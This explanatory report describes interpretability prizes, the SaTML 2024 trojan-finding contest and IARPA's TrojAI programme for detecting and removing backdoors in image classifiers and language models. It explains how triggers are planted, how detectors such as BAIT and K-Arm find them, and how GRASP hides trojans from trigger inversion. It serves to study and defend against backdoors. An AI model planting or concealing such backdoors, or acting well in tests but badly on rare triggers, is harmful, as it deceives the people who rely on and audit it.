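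The money funds grants for promising research plans and awards for completed work. Martian judges both by how much progress a paper could make on the four problems. Its call does not include a marking scheme or rank the problems by importance. Martian welcomes mathematical theory, benchmarks, methods that transfer between models, and tools for regulators. Nine outside researchers, including Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, reviewed the text of the call, but Martian does not name them as judges. It does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

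Martian's advice to entrants is stricter than its own procedure. Martian warns against "grading on a curve", or comparing an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. It wants comparisons with simple alternatives such as linear probes and better prompts, and tests on models whose mechanism is already known. Judges can look for this evidence in a finished paper, but with a grant application they have to guess whether it will appear.

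### Insight, truth and agreement among judges

Human judges can reward work that the organisers did not foresee. The formula gave no credit for Duke's display, but FICO's staff could still pay for it. Martian's judges can compare a theorem with a debugging tool, which no single formula could do sensibly. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, has kept a discretionary prize for algorithmic ideas in a contest that otherwise uses a formula, presumably for similar reasons.

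An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four audiences: people who make decisions with a system's help, people affected by those decisions, regulators, and developers. FICO's judges were data scientists, who are closest to developers. Their scores are poor evidence of what a rejected applicant would understand, let alone what the applicant could do about the rejection.

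A panel cannot establish that an explanation is true by reading it. Someone has to change the suspected cause, here the record of missed payments, and see whether the prediction changes, as with the source tags on the horse photographs. Even in contests where the organisers know the mechanism, people have disputed whether a puzzle counts as solved.

Judges also disagree. The NeurIPS conference measured this in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers the first time and 23% the second. Both committees reject most papers, so these disagreements affect a large share of the accepted ones. If each committee accepts 250 papers out of 1,000 and they disagree on 230, each rejects 115, or 46%, of the papers the other accepts. Committees that picked at random would disagree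 on 375, so expert judgement does carry information, but a paper near the top of one committee's list may well be rejected by the other.

Those reviewers were deciding whether to publish papers, so the figures may not transfer exactly to prizes. The FICO challenge offers a much smaller comparison. IBM came first in the organisers' test, and Duke came first in FICO's own assessment. The two assessments used different criteria, so the split shows that the choice of criteria can decide who wins, but it does not measure how consistent the judges were.

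## The 2024 contest that tested tools on human participants

The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which met in Toronto in April 2024. It tested tools on a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier. The organisers planted trojans in the network, showed each tool's output to 100 paid participants, and counted how many recognised the trigger. This was a stricter test than FICO's challenge, where an explanation could score well even if it misdescribed the model, because the judges only had to predict the model's output.

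One of the organisers, Stephen Casper of MIT, had explained his interest in trojans in an interview with Filan (2023). He described finding a trojan as an interpretability problem and removing it as a robustness problem. He was also interested in trojans because they resemble a worse danger, an AI system that behaves well in every ordinary test but badly on rare inputs.

### One classifier with 16 trojans

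The contest reused the benchmark that Casper and colleagues had published in 2023. They started from a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and trained it for two more passes over poisoned data. This cost it 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs. For each trojan they picked the target class, meaning the wrong answer that the trigger produces, at random. They disclosed 12 trojans, four of each type:

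- **Patch:** the trigger is a small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph. A smiley emoji produces the answer "bullfrog". The patch covers about 8% of the image, and the researchers blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to react to sharp borders.
- **Style:** the trigger is the look of the whole image. When an algorithm redraws a photograph in the texture of elephant skin, the network answers "ice cream".
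- **Natural feature:** the trigger is an object that was in the photograph all along. The researchers used a detector to find training photographs with forks and relabelled some of them "cicada", about one training image in 1,500.

Casper and colleagues consider the natural-feature trojans the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns in much the same way to associate forks with food. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on photographs of one class of object. For example, a green star turns a wallet into an "orangutan" but should not affect other objects. An investigator therefore has to find the right combination of trigger and object. The network also had four secret natural-feature trojans, which the organisers kept for a separate challenge.

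### What the participants saw

The 2023 study tested nine feature synthesis tools, which build a picture of the trigger from scratch. To investigate "cicada", such a tool starts with a random image, calculates which changes would raise the network's score for "cicada", makes them, and repeats this many times. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, something like a fork may appear in the image.

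The tools differ mainly in which images they can produce. Some adjust pixels directly, which often produces patterns people cannot recognise. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) instead adjust the internal settings of an image generator, so the results look more like real objects. SNAFUE makes images this way, then searches 265,457 real images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network.

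Each tool made 100 pictures per trojan and kept the ten that best achieved its own objective. Participants saw these ten pictures and chose which of eight possible triggers they resembled, so a random guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. Casper and colleagues chose wrong options that were similar to the right one in colour or meaning, and added a question with an obvious answer to catch inattentive participants. Each tool had its own group of 100 participants, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools together.

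RFLA-Perturb, a version of RFLA, was the best single tool and led participants to the right answer 47% of the time. The next two, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, reached 42% and 39%, and the three worst tools scored between 12% and 18%. All three leading tools came from Casper's research group, so inviting outsiders to compete was useful. The group that saw all nine tools together scored 49%, a lead over RFLA-Perturb that was too small to be statistically significant. That 49% became the record for contest entrants to beat.

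Different tools succeeded on different trojans. For the fork, 98% of participants chose correctly with RFLA-Perturb and 1% with RFLA-Gen, while for the strawberry the figures were 10% and 69%. Casper and colleagues concluded that researchers should build a toolbox instead of looking for one best method. But participants who saw the pictures from every tool averaged only 70% on the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, while the best single tool for each trojan had a success rate of at least 69% and an average of 89%. The participants who saw everything had misleading pictures alongside the helpful ones and were not told which to trust.

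The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21% for any tool. They concluded that human trials, although expensive, remain the better standard.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

The same study tested 16 attribution tools (also called saliency tools), which produce heatmaps. These tools need a photograph that already contains whatever triggers the fault, as the tagged horse photographs did, so Casper and colleagues made the task easier by supplying 100 photographs with the patches pasted in. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true position for two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

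They compared the attribution tools with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. Most of the tools did little or no better. Five did slightly better on average, and only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the network's answer changes.

This is poor performance for tools meant to explain a network. However, no participants saw these heatmaps, and correlation is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. A heatmap that highlighted only the smiley's eyes and mouth would match the full patch poorly, but a person might still recognise the trigger from it.

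### The rules of the two challenges

The contest offered $4,000 for the method that beat the 49% record by the most, according to its official page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 disclosed trojans, with code that reproduced those pictures or captions. The organisers then surveyed 100 people, as in the original study. The organisers rejected entries that consisted entirely of someone else's existing code.

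The second challenge was to name the triggers of the four secret trojans "by any means necessary". Entrants knew the target classes, such as "lawn mower", but not the triggers. They had one guess per trojan, and those who guessed correctly split $1,000 for each. This challenge used no human test participants and no list of options.

### How the four featured entries worked

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four new methods. The simplest is Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs. It adjusts the pixels of an image until the network responds strongly to it as an example of the target class. It places few restrictions on how the image may look, so that the result reflects what the network learned and not assumptions built into the tool about what a realistic picture looks like. However, people find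 such images harder to recognise.

Along with the trojan, a network learns many ordinary features of a class, and these can dominate the generated images. Tagade and Rumbelow rewarded variety among the images, hoping that some would show the trigger. They also stopped simply maximising the class score, which had tended to hide trojans behind the stronger ordinary features. They warn that the method may still be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

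TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, which represents both text and images as lists of numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Train a simple linear conversion from CLIP's numbers to the activations of the network under investigation.
2. Pass a word such as "fork" through CLIP and the conversion. The result is a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations that should correspond to forks.
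3. Multiply each entry of the vector by the effect of that activation on the class score, and add up the products. A high total means that more "fork" in the activations raises the score for the class.
4. Repeat this for a long list of words, and rank them.

In an invented example, three activations have effects of 2, −1 and 0.5 on "cicada", and the concept vector for "fork" is (0.8, 0.1, 0.4). The sensitivity of "cicada" to "fork" is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7. "Insect" might score 2.4 and rank higher, because cicadas are insects. To remove such expected words automatically, Nicolson computed the same scores for an ordinary ImageNet network without trojans and ranked words by the difference. If the clean network gives 2.4 for "insect" and 0.2 for "fork", the differences are 0 and 1.5, so "fork" moves to the top.

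TextCAVs can only rank the words it is given. For the contest, Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class. A person can also add words by hand and see the result at once.

FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It first makes a rough patch that pushes the network towards the target class, with a penalty if the patch starts to look like the class itself. According to the code page by Moore and Shriver, the user has to supply five typical images of the class for this penalty. Next, a captioning program based on CLIP describes the patch. Finally, a diffusion model, which turns rough pictures into realistic ones, redraws the patch, guided by the description. This makes the result easier to recognise, but if the description is wrong, the redrawing may turn a vague picture into a clear one of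 the wrong thing.

RFLA-Gen2, by JiEun Yun and colleagues at UNIST in South Korea, extends RFLA-Gen from the 2023 study. It retrains an image generator to produce pictures that do not resemble the target class but make the network choose that class when they are pasted onto photographs. The team then used a clean network to decide which pictures to keep. If a carrot makes the trojaned network classify an image as a drum, for example, that network may also confuse drums with classes that look like carrots, while a clean network does not. For natural-feature trojans, the team checked whether the trojaned network placed a generated picture in one of these newly confused classes.

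### The scores

RFLA-Gen2 won and was the only entry to beat the old record of 49%. FEUD came second with an average of 45%, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, gives FEUD's detailed results. The table compares FEUD with the two best results from 2023.

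| Trigger | Type | Attack success rate | RFLA-Perturb | All nine tools | FEUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | 95.8% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 93% | 73% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0% | 37% | 55% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 10% | 35% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 16% | 4% | 5% |
| Jelly beans | Style | 96.0% | 6% | 7% | 27% |
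| Wood grain | Style | 82.0% | 26% | 7% | 5% |
| Fork | Natural | 30.8% | 98% | 88% | 85% |
| Apple | Natural | 38.7% | 61% | 94% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural | 37.2% | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural | 42.8% | 61% | 45% | 76% |
| Average | | | 47% | 49% | 45% |

FEUD's captions help explain its scores. For the clownfish trojan, the caption was "there is a picture of a clownfish in the water", and 92% of participants chose the clownfish. For the apple, the caption was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and only 3% chose correctly.

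FEUD averaged 59% on patches (the mean of 82%, 92%, 45% and 17%) and 63% on natural features, but only 12.5% on styles, the rate expected from guessing. Its designers had built it mainly for patches, but Reese and colleagues note that most other entries also did badly on styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to depict a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the pictures. Testing participants on perfect reconstructions of the style triggers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

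Trojans that worked more often were not necessarily easier to find. The style trojans worked on at least 82% of photographs but were hard to identify. The natural-feature trojans worked on fewer than half, yet they were the easiest type to identify with RFLA-Perturb, with an average success rate of 80%. How easy a trojan is to find may depend more on whether its trigger is an object that a tool can draw. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because participants chose among words for natural features and among images for the other two types.

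### How precise the scores are

When *n* people answer a question and a share *p* of them are right, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For FEUD's 45% on the green star, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and 55%. If all 100 people guessed, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the score would usually fall between 6% and 19%, so FEUD's 17% on the strawberry is no evidence that its pictures helped.

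Some scores are too far from the 12.5% expected by chance to be luck, even where the tool seems to have failed. FEUD's caption for the jelly beans trojan described a dog in a basket with a cake, but 27% of participants chose jelly beans. TABOR, one of the nine tools in the 2023 study, scored 45% on the same trojan with pictures that looked like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the other seven. Five of the 108 scores for single tools in that study were 0%, although 100 people guessing evenly would all be wrong only about once in 600,000 surveys. A single score slightly above or below chance is therefore weak evidence of whether people understood the picture.

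The small number of trojans adds more uncertainty than the number of participants. If participants' answers to different questions are independent, the choice of participants gives FEUD's average over the 12 questions a standard error of about one point. The choice of triggers gives it a standard error of about nine points, because there were only four triggers of each type and FEUD's scores varied widely within each type. All entries were tested on the same 12 triggers, which makes the comparison between them somewhat fairer, but the ranking could still change with a new set because tools that did well on one trigger often failed on another.

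### The secret trojans

Five entrants tried the second challenge. The fifth, Hieu Minh "Jord" Nguyen of Apart Research, used the existing tool SNAFUE. The table shows the entrants' guesses, with wrong ones in italics.

| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
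| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, although the secret trojans worked on only 18% to 40% of photographs. This result is stronger evidence than a similar score in the survey, because a random guess at an unknown object would almost never be right. Two of SNAFUE's mistakes resemble a weakness that Casper and colleagues had already described, in which the tool finds ordinary features of the target class, since boxing gloves are used with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum.

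TextCAVs placed third in the survey but found every secret trigger. The secret trojans all used natural features as triggers, so they included none of the styles that almost everyone had failed to identify. The person searching for them was also an expert who could try one idea after another, while survey participants had to interpret a fixed set of outputs.

### Advantages that a real investigator would lack

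Entrants to the main challenge knew the 12 answers while developing their methods. They could adjust a tool until its picture for "cicada" looked like a fork, and the rule about reproducible code did not prevent this. UNIST (2024) credits its team's victory partly to carefully adjusting the method's settings. That is ordinary good practice, but with known answers it can produce settings that work only for these 12 triggers. RFLA-Gen2 also found all four secret trojans, which is some reassurance, but this does not show how well it would do on unknown patches or styles.

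Entrants also knew which classes to investigate, whereas an engineer who suspects a fault somewhere in an ImageNet classifier may have to examine all 1,000. At ten pictures per class, that means looking at 10,000 pictures, most of which would show no sign of a fault.

The multiple-choice list gave participants another advantage, since they could guess. If those who recognised nothing guessed evenly among the options, FEUD's average of 45% means that about 37% of answers came from real recognition, and the other correct answers were lucky guesses. But the survey was harder than real debugging in that participants could not test their ideas on the network. FEUD's caption for the strawberry trojan mentioned "a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it", and only 17% of participants chose the strawberry. An engineer with this caption could paste different fruits onto photographs of red wolves,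 the class on which this trojan works, and see which one makes the network output "goose".

Both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean reference model. Having one is realistic if someone may have tampered with a copy of a public network, because the original is still available. If a fault arose naturally in the original training, there is no clean version to compare against. A reference is helpful but not essential, since Prototype Generation found three of the four triggers without one.

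All these results also come from a single network, to which the researchers added the trojans after ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues found that the same quirk in language models was easy or hard to find depending on the training method, which is a reason to repeat the test on networks made in other ways.

Casper and colleagues accept that many real faults do not resemble trojans, but argue that the task provides "a basic sanity check", because a tool that cannot find a planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler, unknown one. The 2023 paper makes a more cautious claim, that failure on the benchmark may not be strong evidence against a tool. That seems right for heatmaps and for styles, where the measurement may be the problem. Success is easier to interpret. It shows that RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs can identify an unknown object that triggers a known wrong answer, at least in a network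 of this kind.

### The same tools on other faults

Some of the best evidence on natural faults comes from SNAFUE, although it did worst on the secret trojans. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues applied it to a smaller ImageNet network, a ResNet-18, with no planted trojans. Earlier researchers had found nine cases in which pasting one object into a photograph of another fooled such a network. SNAFUE found pictures that worked for all nine without human help.

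The method also found new faults. Pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope led the network to answer "carton", and pasting a young child onto a photograph of a tandem bicycle led it to answer "tricycle". The researchers confirmed the faults by pasting the pictures onto photographs and checking the network's answers. The method worked much better when the two classes were similar. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 pictures succeeded on at least half of the photographs.

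After the contest, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) tried their TextCAVs method on a network that reads chest X-rays. They planted a bias without changing any labels, by removing from the training data every patient who had atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker. The network could therefore learn to look for the device instead of the disease. This bias is closer to a natural fault than a pasted emoji is, because hospital data can have the same gap by accident.

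Testing the biased network only on similarly biased data would have hidden the problem. Its AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on such data but 0.68 on the ordinary test set, where a network trained on the full data reached 0.73. Nicolson and colleagues then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their influence on the diagnosis. Of the top 50 sentences for the biased network, 44 mentioned support devices and only two concerned atelectasis.

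The test was not blind, because the researchers knew what they had planted and labelled the sentences themselves. The ordinary network also had 13 sentences about support devices in its top 50. It may have learned the same shortcut to a lesser degree without anyone planting it. But Nicolson and colleagues point out that irrelevant sentences can also come from errors in the conversion between CLIP and the network, or from noise in the sensitivity scores, and they could not tell which explanation was right.

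## The TrojAI programme and how its detectors did outside their own tests

The SaTML contest tested tools on a single network and relied on people to interpret the output. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, asked for software that could examine a network without human help and estimate how likely it was to have a trojan. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. By the end, the testers had trained 19,264 networks for it, about half of them with trojans.

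In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get finished models from contractors or public websites and cannot check the training data. NIST, which ran the tests, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier with a trojan that makes it mistake a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. The buyer doesn't know the trigger or the target class, and may have no reason to suspect this network.

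### Rounds, containers and hidden networks

IARPA paid four research teams, led by the chip designer Arm, the research institutes ICSI and SRI International, and the government contractor Peraton. Anyone else could enter too, although IARPA had hoped for more outside involvement than it got. The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that judge the sentiment of a text, find objects in photographs, detect malware or steer an agent across a grid, and the programme eventually added language models. A round worked as follows:

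1. The testers trained clean and trojaned networks and divided them into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. In the first round, these had 1,000, 100 and 100 networks.
2. They published the training set with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and the software it needs, and uploaded it.
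4. NIST ran the container on the test networks, on a machine with no internet connection. For each network, the detector gave a probability that it had a trojan.
5. NIST published the score on a leaderboard. The team could submit again after about 12 hours.
6. The testers ran detectors on the holdout set to find out whether teams had tuned them to the test set.

The testers did not send the teams the hidden networks, which NIST calls "sequestered", because IARPA wanted automatic tools and researchers could have examined the networks by hand. Detectors also had to be fast. In an August 2022 round on object detection, teams had ten minutes per network, while several existing tools needed 50 hours on average.

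The triggers included coloured polygons stuck on traffic signs, photo filters over a whole image, and words or phrases in a text. Some image triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. The testers also put polygons on other signs and kept the correct labels, so that a network would not simply learn that a polygon means "speed limit sign". In one group of language models, the trigger made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

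### Reading the weights

Most detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. A weight-analysis detector computes summary statistics of the suspect network's weights, such as the mean, spread and largest value in each layer, without running the network. A second classifier, trained on the published networks, learns which values tend to go with a trojan.

A team at the University of California San Diego found a simpler sign that works for some trojans. If a trigger sends inputs from every class to one target class, that class has to cover both its own normal examples and anything containing the trigger, so its weights in the network's last layer tend to have an unusually large sum. In an invented example, the sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 4.9. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour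 by the full range. Here the result is (4.9 − 2.4)/(4.9 − 2.0), or 0.86. With five values, a result above about 0.71 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Weight analysis was quick and often accurate. One simple version, from the ICSI team, had an AUC of 0.99 on networks that detect malicious PDF files and 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text. It did worse on larger networks. Learning a trojan requires large changes to some weights in a small network, but a large network can learn one through small changes to many weights.

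Detectors' results also depended on how the testers had trained the networks. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the units have no natural order. If all the networks start as copies of one trained model, a given weight plays a similar role in each, and a detector can compare the weights directly. This doesn't work when each network starts from random weights, but one remedy is to sort the weights of each layer by size before comparing them. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On ResNets in one TrojAI round that probably shared a starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, because sorting discards information about position. The testers trained networks from scratch where they could, to make the problem harder and more realistic.

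### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the network and tries to reconstruct the trigger, much as the feature synthesis tools in the SaTML contest did. For an image classifier, the detector looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign most pictures to a given class, then compares the patch sizes across classes. An unusually small patch for one class suggests a trojan. In the umbrella example, a patch covering 3% of the picture might be enough to produce "violin", while every other class needs at least 20%.

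Searching every class thoroughly takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, divides the work into short rounds and spends most of its time on classes whose patches are already small or are shrinking quickly. It occasionally returns to the others, in case the true target's patch shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known tools.

Text is harder to search because a program cannot change one word gradually into another. Detectors therefore search over weighted mixtures of words. A mixture might start as 30% "table", 25% "river" and small shares of many other words, which the program then gradually shifts towards a single word.

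For language models, Purdue's BAIT searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed sentence assigns its words such high probability that, given the first word, it tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first token and flags the model if one of them leads to a continuation with very high probability whatever the prompt. It scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round.

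The trojans in that round were unusually easy to detect because their triggers and replies were fixed phrases. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a trojaned model would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury". The testers later changed the design, which led to the invented advertisements. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues consider trojan detection in large language models unsolved, since a trigger could also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

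They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. Purdue's detectors had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images and text. The table compares the two families in four rounds, using the best AUCs from the final report's chapters on them.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
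| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the first of the two object-detection rounds, in August 2022, all the networks came from one dataset and had one of two designs, so the published networks used to train a classifier were very similar to the hidden ones. The second round, in February 2023, mixed several datasets and designs, and weight analysis became much less accurate.

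Engineers can also check the result of trigger inversion by pasting the reconstructed patch onto new photographs and seeing whether the network fails, whereas weight analysis gives only an estimate of how likely the network is to contain a trojan. But most inversion methods rely on the trigger being small and consistent, which an attacker can exploit. Researchers on the programme built GRASP, a way of planting trojans that hides them from trigger inversion.

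### The price of a confident mistake

In the early rounds, the main score was cross-entropy. For each network, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. A detector scores 0.01 if it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, 4.61 if it gives the wrong answer 0.99, and infinity if it gives the wrong answer 1. The programme's target was an average of 0.345, about half the score for guessing.

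Suppose a detector is right about nine networks out of ten and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is (9 × 0.01 + 4.61)/10, or 0.47, which misses the target. If the team replaces every 0.99 with 0.9 and every 0.01 with 0.1, the average falls to (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10, or 0.325, which meets the target even though the detector is still wrong about the same network.

Teams soon discovered this and spent much time adjusting their probabilities. Those that did not could score very badly. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 0.5.

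The leaderboard already showed AUC, and the programme eventually made it the main measure. The choice of measure could change which team looked better. In the PDF round, the detectors from Boston University that qualified for a later analysis had an average AUC of 0.976, against 0.956 for ICSI's. ICSI's did much better on cross-entropy, where lower is better, with 0.266 against 0.459.

AUC removes the reward for hedging, but it doesn't measure whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities, which a buyer needs to know. A detector that gives every trojaned network 0.4 and every clean one 0.3 has a perfect AUC, yet anyone who reads those scores as probabilities would accept all the networks as safe.

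### New networks from the same round and from other rounds

After the rounds, the testers used the submitted detectors for further experiments. They first looked for overfitting in the February 2021 image round, which had 1,007 training networks, 288 test networks and 288 holdout networks. Detectors often did better on the training set than on the hidden test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from a team that included Purdue did very well on the training networks but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training set and better on both hidden sets.

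Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had extracted information about the test networks through repeated submissions. This agrees with the results from Kaggle, although TrojAI's test sets were much smaller. If a detector classifies 90% of networks correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 288 networks will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a small amount of adaptive overfitting.

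The testers then took detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers with trojans, but many detectors that had done well in their own round failed in another. Detectors that one team had built for the December round did well there but poorly in the other two. The team that included Purdue submitted several December detectors that also worked on the August networks, but none worked well on the February ones.

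That team's February detectors did well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones. This is an improvement, but the team had already worked on those earlier rounds, so the results are weaker evidence of generality than success on a later round would have been.

NIST kept the test networks on its own servers so that entrants could not inspect them, and limits on submissions made it hard to tune a detector to them. But the hidden networks came from the same production process as the published ones, with the same types of trigger, designs and training methods, so a detector could do well by learning the features of that process. NIST warns in the leaderboard's documentation that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

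Some detectors did transfer to new conditions. SRI's detector for grid-crossing agents measures how each part of what an agent sees affects its choices. A clean agent is less likely to step forward if there is lava ahead, but the trojaned agents lacked this aversion. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 when the lava formed a line with one gap. When the testers scattered the lava at random and used a different trigger, it had an AUC of 0.98 without any adjustment. BAIT also kept its perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the language-model round. Both methods test for an effect of the trojan on behaviour, which may be why they depended less on how the testers had made the networks.

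Detectors with a good average score can also fail badly on part of a round. For the January 2022 text round, the testers analysed 25 detectors with an average AUC of 0.88. Overall, these correctly classified 86% of the networks without one kind of phrase trigger, but only 32% of those with it. All the networks with that trigger were trojaned, so the detectors missed about two thirds of them, and an attacker who knew this could choose that trigger.

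The testers hoped to find general rules about which networks are hard to check, but the results often differed between rounds. Detectors did worse on less accurate networks in one image round and on more accurate ones in another. There were also far too many possible networks to test them all. In the February 2021 round, the settings the testers could control allowed about 900 million different networks, and they had results for about 300.

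### Weaker trojans

Attackers may also plant trojans that work only some of the time, but the testers excluded many networks with such trojans from the rounds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of leftover networks, includes some that did not meet the programme's requirements for accuracy or attack success rate. These requirements made the answer key more reliable, but they also meant that detectors were mostly tested on strong trojans.

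In a separate study, the testers took four detectors with perfect AUCs on a language-model round and ran them on 12 models with weaker trojans. The detectors' AUCs varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. Weaker trojans made much less difference on a question-answering round, where the median loss in AUC was under 0.05. A dozen models give only a rough estimate of AUC, but the study shows that detectors with identical perfect scores can perform very differently on weaker trojans.

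A trojan that works on 30% of attempts may still be good enough for an attacker who can try several times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A low attack success rate also does not always make a trojan hard to find. In the SaTML contest, triggers that worked on fewer than half of the photographs were among the easiest to identify.

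### Looking inside the network, and repairing it

The testers also studied how trojans appear in a network's activations. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.998 for trojans trained one way and 0.865 for trojans trained another way. Szablewski and colleagues found that results for harmless quirks in language models similarly depended on the training method. Sparse autoencoders did not easily isolate features that corresponded to the trojan. FEUD, the runner-up in the SaTML contest, came from the same line of research.

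The result for sparse autoencoders matters more for finding unknown faults. Training a probe requires examples labelled with the property being sought. Contest organisers can supply them because they planted the trojan, but a buyer who suspects an unknown trigger usually cannot. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require labels, so it could in principle reveal a trojan that nobody had thought of.

From 2022 the programme also worked on removing trojans. Its main score for this, called fidelity, multiplies the proportional fall in attack success rate by the share of normal accuracy that remains. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For clean networks, fidelity is just the share of accuracy that remains.

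In a language-model round in late 2024, the best entry on one version of the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. For comparison, a tool that changed nothing would have scored 0.43, because nine of the 21 models were clean, judging by the leaderboard's averages. One method reached 0.94 on image classifiers, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean.

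### Faults that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because clean networks also have faults. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show both. They call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them much like planted ones. Clean networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. A trigger-inversion detector may find a small patch that reliably fools a clean network and wrongly flag the network as trojaned.

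To reduce this confusion, the testers made the networks as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary networks often lack this training. Patches that worked on clean networks were common in the August 2020 round, which did not use it. False alarms may therefore be more common on networks from outside the programme than they were in the later rounds.

Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to separate natural patches from planted ones. Suppose a network recognises two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the network mistake Alex for Brian may simply contain Brian's nose. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two men, so that swapping these units' activations swaps the network's answers. It then finds the units through which the patch works. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats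 the patch as natural and dismisses the detector's alarm. Adding Ex-Ray raised the overall accuracy of one existing detector by 17–41% and of another by 25%.

In object detection, a patch's success rate was not enough to distinguish a real trigger from a natural weakness in the network. Patches that exploited natural weaknesses sometimes worked on more than half of the images, while reconstructions of real triggers often worked on only 50% to 70%. Purdue's detector therefore also used the network's confidence score for each object it found.

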